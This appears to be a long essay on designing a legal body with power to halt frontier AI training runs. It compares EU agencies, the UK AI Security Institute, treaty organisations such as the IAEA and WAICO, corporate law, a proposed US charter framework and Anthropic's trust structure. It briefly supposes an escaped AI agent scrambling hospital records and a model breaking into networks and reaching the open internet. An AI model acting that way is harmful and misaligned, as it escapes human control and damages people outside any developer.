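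Drafters could copy that arrangement for halt orders, and a day's delay would rarely matter. But the commissioners would again have the final say on the most contested halts, and they might be negotiating a trade deal at the time.

The EU also needs a basis in its treaties for any new power. ESMA's powers rest on the EU's authority to harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. That authority easily covers a ban on selling a model, but an order to stop a training run is harder to justify because there is not yet anything to sell. The legislature could argue that different halt rules in 27 countries would soon divide the market. This is plausible, but no court has tested it.

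If the EU created such an agency, abolishing it would be fairly difficult, because the Commission would have to propose the repeal and both the European Parliament and the member states' ministers would have to agree. This is close to the two-body consent that would suit the Authority's charter.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-known teams for testing frontier models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal personality, so its contracts are legally those of the secretary of state. It also has no power to compel developers to do anything, so it relies on their consent to test models before release.

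English law treats a decision by a department's official as the minister's own. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company complained that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the minister answered for the official's decision in Parliament. Likewise, if the Institute finds that a model is dangerous, that is the department's finding, and a minister who dislikes the finding can usually decide what happens to it.

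The minister can also change the Institute's purpose. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. He did not need a vote in Parliament. Trustees could not change a charity's purposes so easily.

A statute could make the Institute a body corporate, as Parliament has done with the Information Commission. The Institute would then employ its own staff and own its test results, and a minister could no longer change its purposes just by issuing a press release. Parliament would still need separate clauses to protect the director from dismissal, stop ministers from giving instructions, require publication of results and oblige developers to provide access. Giving the Institute power to halt training runs would go further, and would probably be the most contested step.

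A later Parliament could undo all of it by simple majority, though not quickly. In August 2010 ministers announced that they would abolish the Audit Commission, a statutory body that oversaw the auditing of English councils. Parliament did not pass the necessary act until 2014, and the body closed in March 2015. Its supporters could argue their case in public during those years. By contrast, ministers could close the Institute in its present form, or merge it with another team, almost immediately.

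Kyle said in November 2024 that he would legislate to make developers' voluntary commitments binding and to put the Institute at arm's length from ministers. The government had not introduced that bill by autumn 2026. In the House of Lords, Lord Holmes, a Conservative, has twice introduced a private member's bill to create an AI Authority. The Authority would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them, but it could not halt anything. The secretary of state would establish it by regulations, so a minister would write most of its charter and could later propose amendments. Private members' bills rarely pass without the government's support.

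### How a treaty creates a legal person

Training halted in one country can continue in another, so an advocate of the Authority may want several countries to create it jointly by treaty. The leading case on whether a treaty can create a legal person arose from a murder.

In September 1948 members of a Zionist militant group shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator, in Jerusalem. The UN wanted compensation from Israel, which was not yet a member. States had long been able to make such claims against each other, but it was unclear whether an organisation could. The UN Charter gave the UN legal capacity in its members' legal systems, but did not say whether it was a person in international law.

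The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states and advises UN bodies, found in *Reparation for Injuries* (1949) that the UN is an international person, with rights and duties of its own. The Court reasoned that the members had given the UN tasks, such as sending mediators into wars, that it could not carry out without such rights and duties, so they must have intended it to be an international person. The Court added that this did not make the UN a state. Israel paid the UN $54,628 in reparation in 1950.

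Later treaties often settle part of the question in advance. A 1947 convention on the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), provides that they "shall possess juridical personality" and may make contracts, own property and sue (UNIDO, 2010). The clause applies in the legal systems of the states that accept it. For example, an agency can rent an office in Geneva because Swiss law recognises it as a tenant.

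In the 1949 opinion, the Court also held that the UN was a legal person even in relation to Israel, which had not agreed to the UN Charter, because the fifty states that founded the UN represented "the vast majority" of the international community. A smaller organisation cannot rely on this reasoning. If twelve states created the Authority by treaty, another state could refuse to recognise it, much as some national courts once refused to recognise foreign corporations.

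An international Authority might also be hard to sue. The 1947 convention makes the UN's specialised agencies immune from legal proceedings unless they waive their immunity, and most international organisations have similar immunity. This would protect the Authority from hostile governments, but a developer that lost $50 million because the Authority mistakenly halted its work could also find that no national court would hear its claim. The treaty should therefore create a tribunal for such claims.

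An international organisation's legal personality extends only as far as its purposes. In 1993 the WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law. In 1996 the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, because the WHO's job was to deal with the effects of such weapons on health, and those effects are the same whether or not the weapons are lawful. Under what the Court called the *principle of speciality*, states give an organisation powers for particular purposes, and it has no general competence beyond them. This is close to the ultra vires rule that limits a statutory body.

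The Court also said in 1949 that an organisation has unwritten powers if they are essential to its duties. An AI oversight organisation could cite this to justify renting computers to test models on. A power to halt a company's training run would be hard to infer, because the organisation can report on dangers without it and states do not usually give up control over their industries by implication. States that want the organisation to have this power therefore need to write it into the treaty.

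### What inspectors depend on

Proposals for an international AI body often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. For decades, its inspectors have counted fuel rods, installed cameras and put seals on containers in states that distrust one another.

The IAEA's founding statute of 1956 does not by itself give its inspectors a right to enter most facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise to accept inspections, and each then signs its own agreement with the IAEA. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and the IAEA inspects only the facilities they have agreed to open. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection.

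The wording of each agreement determines what IAEA inspectors may look at. Iraq had accepted inspections, but before the 1991 Gulf War the inspectors concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that choose to accept it.

The IAEA also depends on the state to let its inspectors in. In February 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea where it suspected the government was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the IAEA could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

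An AI inspectorate would need the same chain of consent and one more step, because private developers own the leading models, whereas most nuclear facilities belong to states or to companies that states control closely. The United States would have to accept inspections by treaty and then pass a law requiring OpenAI to let the inspectors in. Model weights would also be harder to track than uranium, which is heavy, radioactive and slow to enrich, because someone can copy them onto a few disks. Inspectors might do better to count the specialised chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make.

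States accepted nuclear inspections because the inspections also limited their rivals, and the inspectors' reports have influence even though the IAEA cannot shut down a reactor. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, where a treaty body that verified government-ordered halts would be far easier to negotiate than one that ordered halts itself.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. By 12 August, China's foreign minister was referring to 38 founding states, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an analysis by Сытник, a member of a Russian advisory council. They include Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. No member of the EU or of the G7 group of rich democracies has joined (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*).

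**Personality.** The agreement describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). This wording suggests that WAICO is a legal person but does not list its powers. Under the International Court of Justice's 1949 reasoning, WAICO's functions matter more than this wording. They include running a headquarters, collecting contributions and earning money from joint projects, which WAICO could hardly do without being able to own property and make contracts. Its members will therefore almost certainly treat it as a legal person. The United States has no obligation to do so, because 38 states are not the vast majority of the world's countries.

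**Organs.** According to Magliveras (2026), the WAICO agreement creates only a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual session, but the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership. The agreement does not create a permanent panel of independent scientists, so technical advice will come from the members' own experts or the Secretariat's. Because the headquarters are in Shanghai, many of the people who prepare the Council's decisions may well be Chinese.

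Each state has one vote. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough in an organisation of 29 states, and that one vote would be enough in an organisation of three. Both figures look slightly too low. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. With three members, the quorum is two, and both would have to agree unless one abstained. His worry is still reasonable, since two governments could take decisions for an organisation with "World" in its name.

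WAICO's members pay annual contributions based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses to divide its costs. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes. Сытник observes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of gifts. A Chinese AI company could therefore pay for half the Secretariat's work on technical standards, and the public might not learn of it.

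The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026) reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement in November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian government's resolution. The date may belong only to the resolution, in which case WAICO may not yet exist in law. A member can leave with a year's notice.

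WAICO appears to have no power over developers. Its functions are to share good practice, train people, coordinate national rules and standards, and match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them. None of these involves inspecting a laboratory or ordering it to stop. The agreement covers only civilian AI, so under the principle of speciality WAICO could not examine a military system. Members are to settle their disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration.

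Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty. These would presumably bind the member states, each of which would have to impose them on companies through its own law. They would not apply to American developers unless those developers did business in a member state.

The Business Times argues, probably correctly, that WAICO can shape the use of AI without any authority. A country that buys Chinese models, sends its officials to Shanghai for training and adopts WAICO's technical standards will tend to write its laws to match. Such influence could matter a great deal over ten years, but it would not help in an emergency such as a badly contained model reaching the open internet.

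### Who can dismiss the head?

Treaties often set out how an organisation appoints its head but not how it may dismiss one. The IAEA's statute gives its director general a four-year term and has no clause on removal. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had a similar gap in 2002, when the United States accused its director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty. The member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but his successor was already in office. A treaty that creates the Authority should therefore list the causes for dismissal and let the office-holder stay in post until a tribunal has ruled.

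| Body | Legal person? | Binding powers | Who dismisses its head? | Who can abolish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | No, it is part of the Commission | None of its own, but the Commission can fine developers and restrict models | The Commission | The Commission, though only EU legislation can end the powers |
| ESMA | Yes | Temporary bans on short selling, among others | The member states' ministers, for cause and with the European Parliament's approval | The EU's legislature |
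| UK AI Security Institute | No, it is part of a department | None | The department | The government |
| IAEA | Yes | Inspection, where a state has agreed to it | No stated rule, presumably the member states | The member states |
| WAICO | Almost certainly, once the agreement is in force | None over developers | Presumably the Council | The member states |

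## How governing a state differs from governing a company

A chief executive can stop her company's training run in an afternoon and restart it the next day, without a statute or a hearing. But a company's power reaches fewer people than a state's, and its directors are accountable mostly to its shareholders. These are drawbacks to writing the Authority into a company's constitution, even if companies' existing power over their own work might make that seem easier than persuading a legislature or a group of states to create it.

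### State and company side by side

| | A democratic state | A company |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A constitution that officials and citizens accept | Incorporation under a state's law, and contracts |
| Membership and exit | Most people are born into it and find leaving costly | Shareholders buy and sell, and employees join and resign |
| Use of force | It may arrest and imprison people | It may dismiss people, but needs the state to use force |
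| Purpose | Almost anything its constitution allows | Usually any lawful business, for profit |
| Who may remove the rulers? | Voters, with one vote each | Shareholders, usually with one vote per share |
| Rights against them | Constitutional and human rights | Mainly contract, employment and other ordinary law |
| Courts' scrutiny | Judicial review | The business judgment rule |
| How it ends | Rarely, by break-up, merger or conquest | By a shareholders' vote, bankruptcy or a court order |

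The *business judgment rule* is an American presumption that directors acted properly if they decided honestly, on reasonable information and with no personal stake in the outcome. In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs were the only major league baseball team that played no night games at home. A small shareholder, William Shlensky, sued the directors, arguing that floodlights would draw larger crowds. The majority owner, Philip Wrigley, thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case in 1968 without deciding who was right, because Shlensky had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

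Judges expect a government agency to give reasons they can examine, whereas Wrigley's dislike of night baseball was enough for a company. In 1981 federal officials scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court made them reconsider in 1983, partly because they had not explained why they did not simply require airbags.

The division of powers between states and companies has changed over time. González-Ricoy (2021) notes in *Little Republics* that the English East India Company could pass regulations, imprison people and wage war. Companies have occasionally governed towns too. In the 1940s a shipbuilding company owned all of Chickasaw, Alabama, including the pavements, and a local court convicted Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, of trespass for handing out religious literature there. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1946,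 holding that a company running a town open to the public had to respect freedom of speech. Later judges limited that ruling to places that function as towns, which an AI developer's offices do not.

A company's stated purpose used to limit it much more tightly than it does now. According to The Hedgehog Review (2019), an early American corporation chartered to build a bridge could lose its charter if it had not started work after several years, and it ceased to exist once the bridge was complete. A modern Delaware company can last indefinitely and change its business whenever its directors like. Delaware's attorney general can still ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, but this rarely happens.

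### Who owns the ovens?

Some economists describe a company as a bundle of contracts between investors, workers and suppliers. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), the lawyers Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman pointed out that a company's assets are also separate from its shareholders', a separation that contracts could hardly produce.

Suppose Ann owns a tenth of a bakery company and goes bankrupt owing money to a car dealer. The dealer can take her shares but not the bakery's ovens. Ann could not have taken a tenth of the ovens either. To get her money out, she would have had to sell her shares. Ciepley's *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* contrasts this with a classic partnership, in which departing partners withdrew their portion of the assets and their personal creditors could pursue the firm's property. Lawyers now call the protection of the ovens *entity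 shielding*. *Limited liability* works in the other direction, protecting Ann's house if the bakery cannot pay for its flour.

The bakery's founders could negotiate limited liability with the flour mill, since they have to deal with the mill anyway. Entity shielding by contract would require every shareholder to persuade all her present and future creditors, such as her car dealer and dentist, not to claim the bakery's assets. No shareholder could check that the others had done so. Company law protects those assets at once, even against creditors who have never heard of the bakery.

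A state's property is also separate from its citizens' property. A bankrupt Frenchman's creditors cannot seize a share of the Louvre, and he cannot take one with him if he emigrates. But the state can raise his taxes to pay its debts, whereas Ann can lose only what she invested in the company.

Asset separation makes a company durable enough to spend ten years building a frontier model. It also means the model's weights belong to the company, not to its founders, its investors or the engineers who trained the model.

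### Do companies govern their employees?

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares the modern workplace to a communist dictatorship. The employer owns all the equipment, plans production centrally and exiles people who disobey. Cetty's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government‘* recounts one of her examples, the Ford Motor Company in the early twentieth century. To earn Ford's famous wage, workers had to keep clean homes, eat healthy diets and avoid drink, and inspectors visited unannounced to check.

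Anderson calls a government *private* if it treats its decisions as none of the business of the people it governs. An absolute monarchy can be private in this sense, and a tennis club can be public to its members. In a 2016 article, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras examined six major objections to comparing firms with states. They found all six unconvincing, but did not claim to have settled whether firms should be democratic.

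1. Government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience.
2. Managers can do this to employees.
3. Most American employees have little say in those orders and few ways to challenge them.
4. Such unaccountable power would be wrong in a state.
5. No difference between states and firms makes it acceptable at work.
6. So managers should have to answer to their employees.

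The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz rejected premise 2 in 1972. They argued that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you a tin of tuna, because either side can stop dealing with the other at any time. González-Ricoy replies that a manager who dismisses an employee stays at the firm, whereas an employee cannot remove her manager and can only leave. This reply seems right, so the objection does not refute premise 2.

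Most of the dispute concerns premise 5. Managers cannot imprison people as a state can, for instance. But a state should also answer to its citizens for acts that involve no force, such as making a public apology or deciding how to use its own land. González-Ricoy concludes that force is a reason for stricter checks, and that other kinds of power need checks too.

A worker can change jobs more easily than a citizen can change countries, and the threat of losing good staff restrains managers. Cetty answers that many critics of Anderson assume full employment, which economies rarely have. González-Ricoy compares companies with towns. Moving to the next town is fairly easy, yet nobody concludes that mayors should rule without elections. Residents live under the mayor's decisions until they move, just as employees live under the manager's until they leave. The comparison shows that easy exit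 does not remove the need for checks, but it does not show how much easy exit reduces that need. An engineer with offers from three AI laboratories needs less protection than a warehouse worker in a town with one warehouse.

Employees consent to their jobs, just as people consent to a church's rules or a book club's choices. But employment contracts are deliberately incomplete, so employees agree to follow instructions that nobody has thought of yet. An engineer may join a developer to improve a chatbot and find two years later that her job is to train it to break into computer networks. The law already excuses her from committing crimes, but it is less clear that her original consent covers this work.

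*Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy 2014) considers the objection that only the people who supply a firm's capital should govern it. Ciepley would deny that shareholders own the business, because a bakery's shareholders cannot use its ovens, sell them or keep anyone away from them. But someone could accept this and still think that shareholders earn votes by taking a risk, since they are paid last if the bakery closes. Employees take a risk too, and most have only one employer, while a pension fund can spread its money over 500 companies. The objection therefore justifies giving shareholders only some of the votes.

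Another objection is that voters already control companies through the legislature. González-Ricoy answers that if voters elected an all-powerful president for life, the election would not make his rule democratic. Likewise, a legislature that leaves managers wide discretion does not make their decisions accountable to the people who must follow them.

Economists also predicted that workers with board seats would consume the firm's assets instead of investing them. A 1994 change in German law made it possible to test this. Newly founded smaller stock corporations no longer had to have worker directors, but existing ones still did. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found in 2021 that the companies with worker directors had invested at least as much as the newer ones and paid similar wages. Workers held only a third of the board seats at these companies, so the result is weaker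 evidence about boards on which they have equal power. Ferreras proposes equal power in a later book, with a chamber of worker representatives alongside the usual board, according to Penguin Random House's *Worker representation is the first step toward democratizing the economy*.

The argument shows that managers' power over employees needs justification and some limits. But Premise 6 does not have to mean elections. Anderson herself lists easier exit, the rule of law at work and constitutional rights for workers as alternatives, although she prefers giving workers a voice in management.

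### Companies as small governments

In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), Ciepley argued that corporations are "franchise governments". The state grants them their legal personality and the authority of their boards, but private people organise and finance them, so they belong in a separate category, neither public nor private. In a later essay, he points out that a board begins to run the company before it has issued any shares, and infers that its authority must come from the charter, and hence from the state.

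This view is a modern relative of the concession theory, which holds that a company's legal personality is a grant from the state. But incorporation now takes only paperwork, so the grant no longer reflects a decision that the company serves the public. Registering a company does not make it an agent of the state, just as registering a marriage does not make the couple agents of the state. A shop owner without a charter can give her assistant the same orders a company could. A company's charter determines who may give orders on its behalf, but the power to give them comes largely from property and employment contracts, as it does for the shop owner.

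Ciepley even asks whether the US Constitution's guarantee of a "republican form of government" might entitle workers to elect their company's board. The guarantee is made to the states of the Union, and the Supreme Court has long left its enforcement mostly to Congress, so workers would be unwise to rely on it. His account of property is much stronger, because the law of asset separation binds third parties, which no private agreement could do.

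Ciepley's *Is the US Government a Corporation?* (2017) argues that written constitutions descend from corporate charters. Massachusetts illustrates the argument. In 1629 Charles I chartered the Massachusetts Bay Company, with a governor, a deputy and eighteen assistants. Its leaders took the charter to New England, where the company's general court, originally a meeting of its members, became the colony's legislature. The state legislature is still called the General Court. Connecticut and Rhode Island kept their royal charters as constitutions for decades after independence. On Ciepley's account, the framers of the federal Constitution kept the form of a charter but replaced the king with the people as the party that grants it.

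Other scholars have traced constitutional government to different sources. The political scientist Donald Lutz, writing in 1988, emphasised the covenants by which Protestant congregations founded churches and towns. The legal historian Philip Hamburger argued in 2008 that judicial review grew out of judges' ordinary duty to decide cases according to law, rather than from special rules for checking the by-laws of corporations. Neither was answering Ciepley, and a constitution can have several sources, but together their accounts make it doubtful that constitutions descend from the company alone.

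A company charter and a constitution also differ in who can enforce them. The king existed before the Massachusetts charter and could go to court over it, and in 1684 an English court annulled it. No one above the American people can enforce their Constitution against the government in this way. The Authority would be closer to the company, because a legislature would grant its charter and could enforce, amend or revoke it.

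The British political theorist David Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023), groups states and companies together as artificial agents, because people built them and they reach decisions by procedures and outlast the individuals who staff them. Runciman calls their rise the "First Singularity", after the name some writers give to a future moment when machines surpass human beings. He credits them with much of modern prosperity and blames them for harm on a scale individuals could not have caused. The comparison is a useful warning to the advocate, because the Authority would be another such agent and could follow its procedures to a terrible decision. But a state or a company needs people to carry out its decisions, and they can refuse. Grouping states with companies also hides a difference in power, since a company has no equivalent of the state's power to dissolve it.

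### Strangers to the company

The comparison between firms and states is meant to protect people who take orders. Some philosophers defend an *all-subjected principle*, which holds that everyone subject to an authority's commands should have a say in them. If an escaped AI agent scrambles a hospital's patient records, the principle does not cover the hospital, because the hospital never took orders from the agent's developer. It may not have bought anything from the developer either. Hugging Face could not have prevented the 2026 attack by selling shares in OpenAI or cancelling a subscription.

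Its position was more like that of a country downwind of another country's factories. In the 1920s and 1930s, smoke from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The farmers did not work for the smelter and could not vote in Canada. They received compensation and limits on the smoke after the American and Canadian governments agreed to send the dispute to a tribunal.

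Giving workers a say would not have solved the farmers' problem. Workers' representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Whatever those directors knew, their presence on the board did not protect the people who breathed the fumes. Staff at a frontier developer may notice a danger before anyone else does, which is a good reason to protect those who report it. But many staff also own shares that would lose value if a training run stopped.

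Shareholders' lawsuits on a company's behalf also don't compensate the people it harms. In 2015 ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors because the board had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety. But the shareholder was suing on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Blue Bell, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims.

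Limited liability can make such claims worth little. Suppose a developer runs a dangerous experiment through a subsidiary that has $20 million, and the model causes $3 billion of damage. Unless a court disregards the separation between the two companies, the victims may have to share the $20 million. A bank can charge more interest when it lends to a company with limited liability, but someone the company injures never had a chance to bargain. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay for such harm in proportion to their holdings, but American law has not adopted the proposal. Even full compensation would come after the harm, and it might be no use in a catastrophe.

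### Two versions of the Authority

If the Authority were a public body, its order to halt a run would bind any developer in the country, whether or not the developer had agreed to the Authority's existence. A statute could extend the order to the owner of the data centre where the run takes place. The developer would also have constitutional rights against the Authority. It could demand reasons for a halt and ask a court to review them, and inspectors might need a warrant to search its offices.

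Suppose that one developer writes the same Authority into its articles. The Authority's order to halt would bind the company's managers, because the articles forbid them to continue after a halt, but it would not bind a rival training an equally dangerous model. Several developers could agree by contract to obey the Authority, but a company that broke its contract might only have to pay damages, and competitors who agree to stop work together may be breaking competition law.

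An oversight body within a company has some advantages over one within a state. Its inspectors could read engineers' messages without a warrant, much as employers already do, and would know about a new training run from the first day. The business judgment rule, or something like it, would make it hard for a shareholder who lost money to overturn a halt. But the same rule would protect a decision to let a dangerous run continue, and the people at risk would usually have no right to enforce the company's articles.

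The company's Authority could also lose its oversight if the company's assets were transferred. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors could have the weights sold to a buyer whose articles contain no such body. The developer could get the same result by moving the run to a sister company. A public Authority would still have jurisdiction over the buyer or the sister company if it were in the same country.

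An oversight body inside a company knows more than a public one and can act with less risk of litigation, but only a public body protects outsiders from developers that have not volunteered for oversight. A legislature could combine the two by requiring every frontier developer to have an internal body with the power to halt training runs, and by giving a public agency the power to act when that body does not.

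### The National AI Charter Act

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed something similar on 1 October 2026, when she released the National AI Charter Act, under which a company would need a public charter to work in AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that the Act is a legislative framework that nobody has yet introduced in Congress, although Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls it a bill. It was still a framework on 4 December, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026).

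An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress itself. Smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Broadband Breakfast reports these other terms:

- Every charter would need fresh approval after ten years.
- Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to it.
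- Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.
- High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release.
- Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order.
- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

Saxena reports that Jayapal, when asked, said Amazon's cloud division would have to sell one or the other. But the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own model to detect fraud would need a charter.

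The framework treats the company's insiders and its potential victims differently. The three board seats resemble the remedies of Anderson and Ferreras, and on a board of twelve their holders could lose every vote nine to three. The tests, the shutdown and a legal duty to prevent public harm would do more for potential victims outside the company, because they do not depend on winning a company vote.

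The shutdown is the closest equivalent to a halt order. If a single inspector could trigger it, the power would depend on one person's will, which premise 1 of the advocate's argument was meant to exclude. A bill could require the Charter Authority to vote before the shutdown or soon after it. Either way, after *Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss the Authority's leaders at will.

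Requiring Congress to approve each large company would revive an old practice with a poor reputation. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures usually granted company charters one at a time, and complaints about bribery and favouritism helped persuade the states to let anyone incorporate by filing papers. Some charters also needed periodic renewal. The second national bank's charter lasted twenty years, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832. The bank had lent money to members of Congress and newspaper editors while seeking their support. A developer whose charter expired in 2037 would have the same reason to seek support in Congress, and a president could threaten a veto for reasons unrelated to safety.

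The immediate obstacle is Donald Trump, who has opposed legislative restrictions on AI. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats from January. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need many Republican votes.

The most severe penalty in the framework is the loss of the charter, which Common Dreams describes as essentially a corporate death penalty. Whether it would be one depends on the kind of charter Congress creates. A national bank exists because of its federal charter, but the large AI developers already exist under state law. A developer that lost its federal charter would have to stop its AI business, but unless the bill also dissolved the company, it would remain a legal person and still own the weights of the dangerous model. When a national bank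 loses its charter, a receiver takes over its assets and protects its depositors. A bill on AI charters would need a similar official to secure the weights and decide what happens to the hospitals and businesses that rely on the company's other models. Without one, officials might hesitate to revoke a large developer's charter even when they had good grounds.

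## Oversight bodies inside AI companies

A developer can set up a body like the Authority without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic and OpenAI have each put a separate body above the directors who run the business, and Meta funds an outside board that can overrule it on one narrow kind of decision. Founders, investors and staff can put heavy pressure on the people who serve on these bodies. In 2023, such pressure reversed a decision by OpenAI's board within five days.

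### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Willison (2026) found from the company's Delaware filings that in 2021 its purpose was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The two versions differ little, but Anthropic's directors and shareholders could change the purpose without asking anyone outside the company.

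In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of particular people, so no member of the public can sue the trustees for neglecting humanity. In a family trust, by contrast, beneficiaries such as a widow or child can go to court if the trustees misuse the money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and arrangements meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

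The trustees' main power comes from their Class T shares, which pay them nothing but let them elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's seven directors. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

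Suppose tests midway through a training run show that a new Claude model can break into well-defended networks and has reached the open internet. The Authority could vote to halt the run. Anthropic's trustees could only urge the directors they had elected to vote for a halt, and replace any who refused. The new directors could then tell the chief executive to stop the run, and dismiss him if he refused. This might work, but it would take several meetings and several people willing to insist on a halt.

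*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important company decisions. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation points to a weaker power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst loops found that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The analyst presumes that the trust would then try to stop the transfer through its directors.

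For about five months in 2026, a vacancy left the trust without the board majority it was entitled to. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the trust had chosen, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie, so he could have decided any vote that split along those lines. Nothing suggests that such a vote took place, and the trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

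The trustees' power also depends on who can change the trust. From the start, Anthropic let sufficiently large majorities of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. It explained that the trust was an experiment and that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* gives this override as its main reason for doubting the trust, because the public did not know how large the majorities had to be. loops later looked for the override in the certificate but did not find it. The certificate allows the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust agrees. loops concludes that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

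### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing plan also gave the seven co-founders a special Class F share. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, however many shares the public buys, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust elects its own directors separately.

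The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and finds that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. Anthropic later added a founder share with no expiry date. If the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

The trust now needs consent to choose a majority of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees elect three on their own, and the other shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding most of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and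 a founder, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The founders and trustees may agree about the seventh director for years, but if they disagree, the trust can count on only three of the seven votes.

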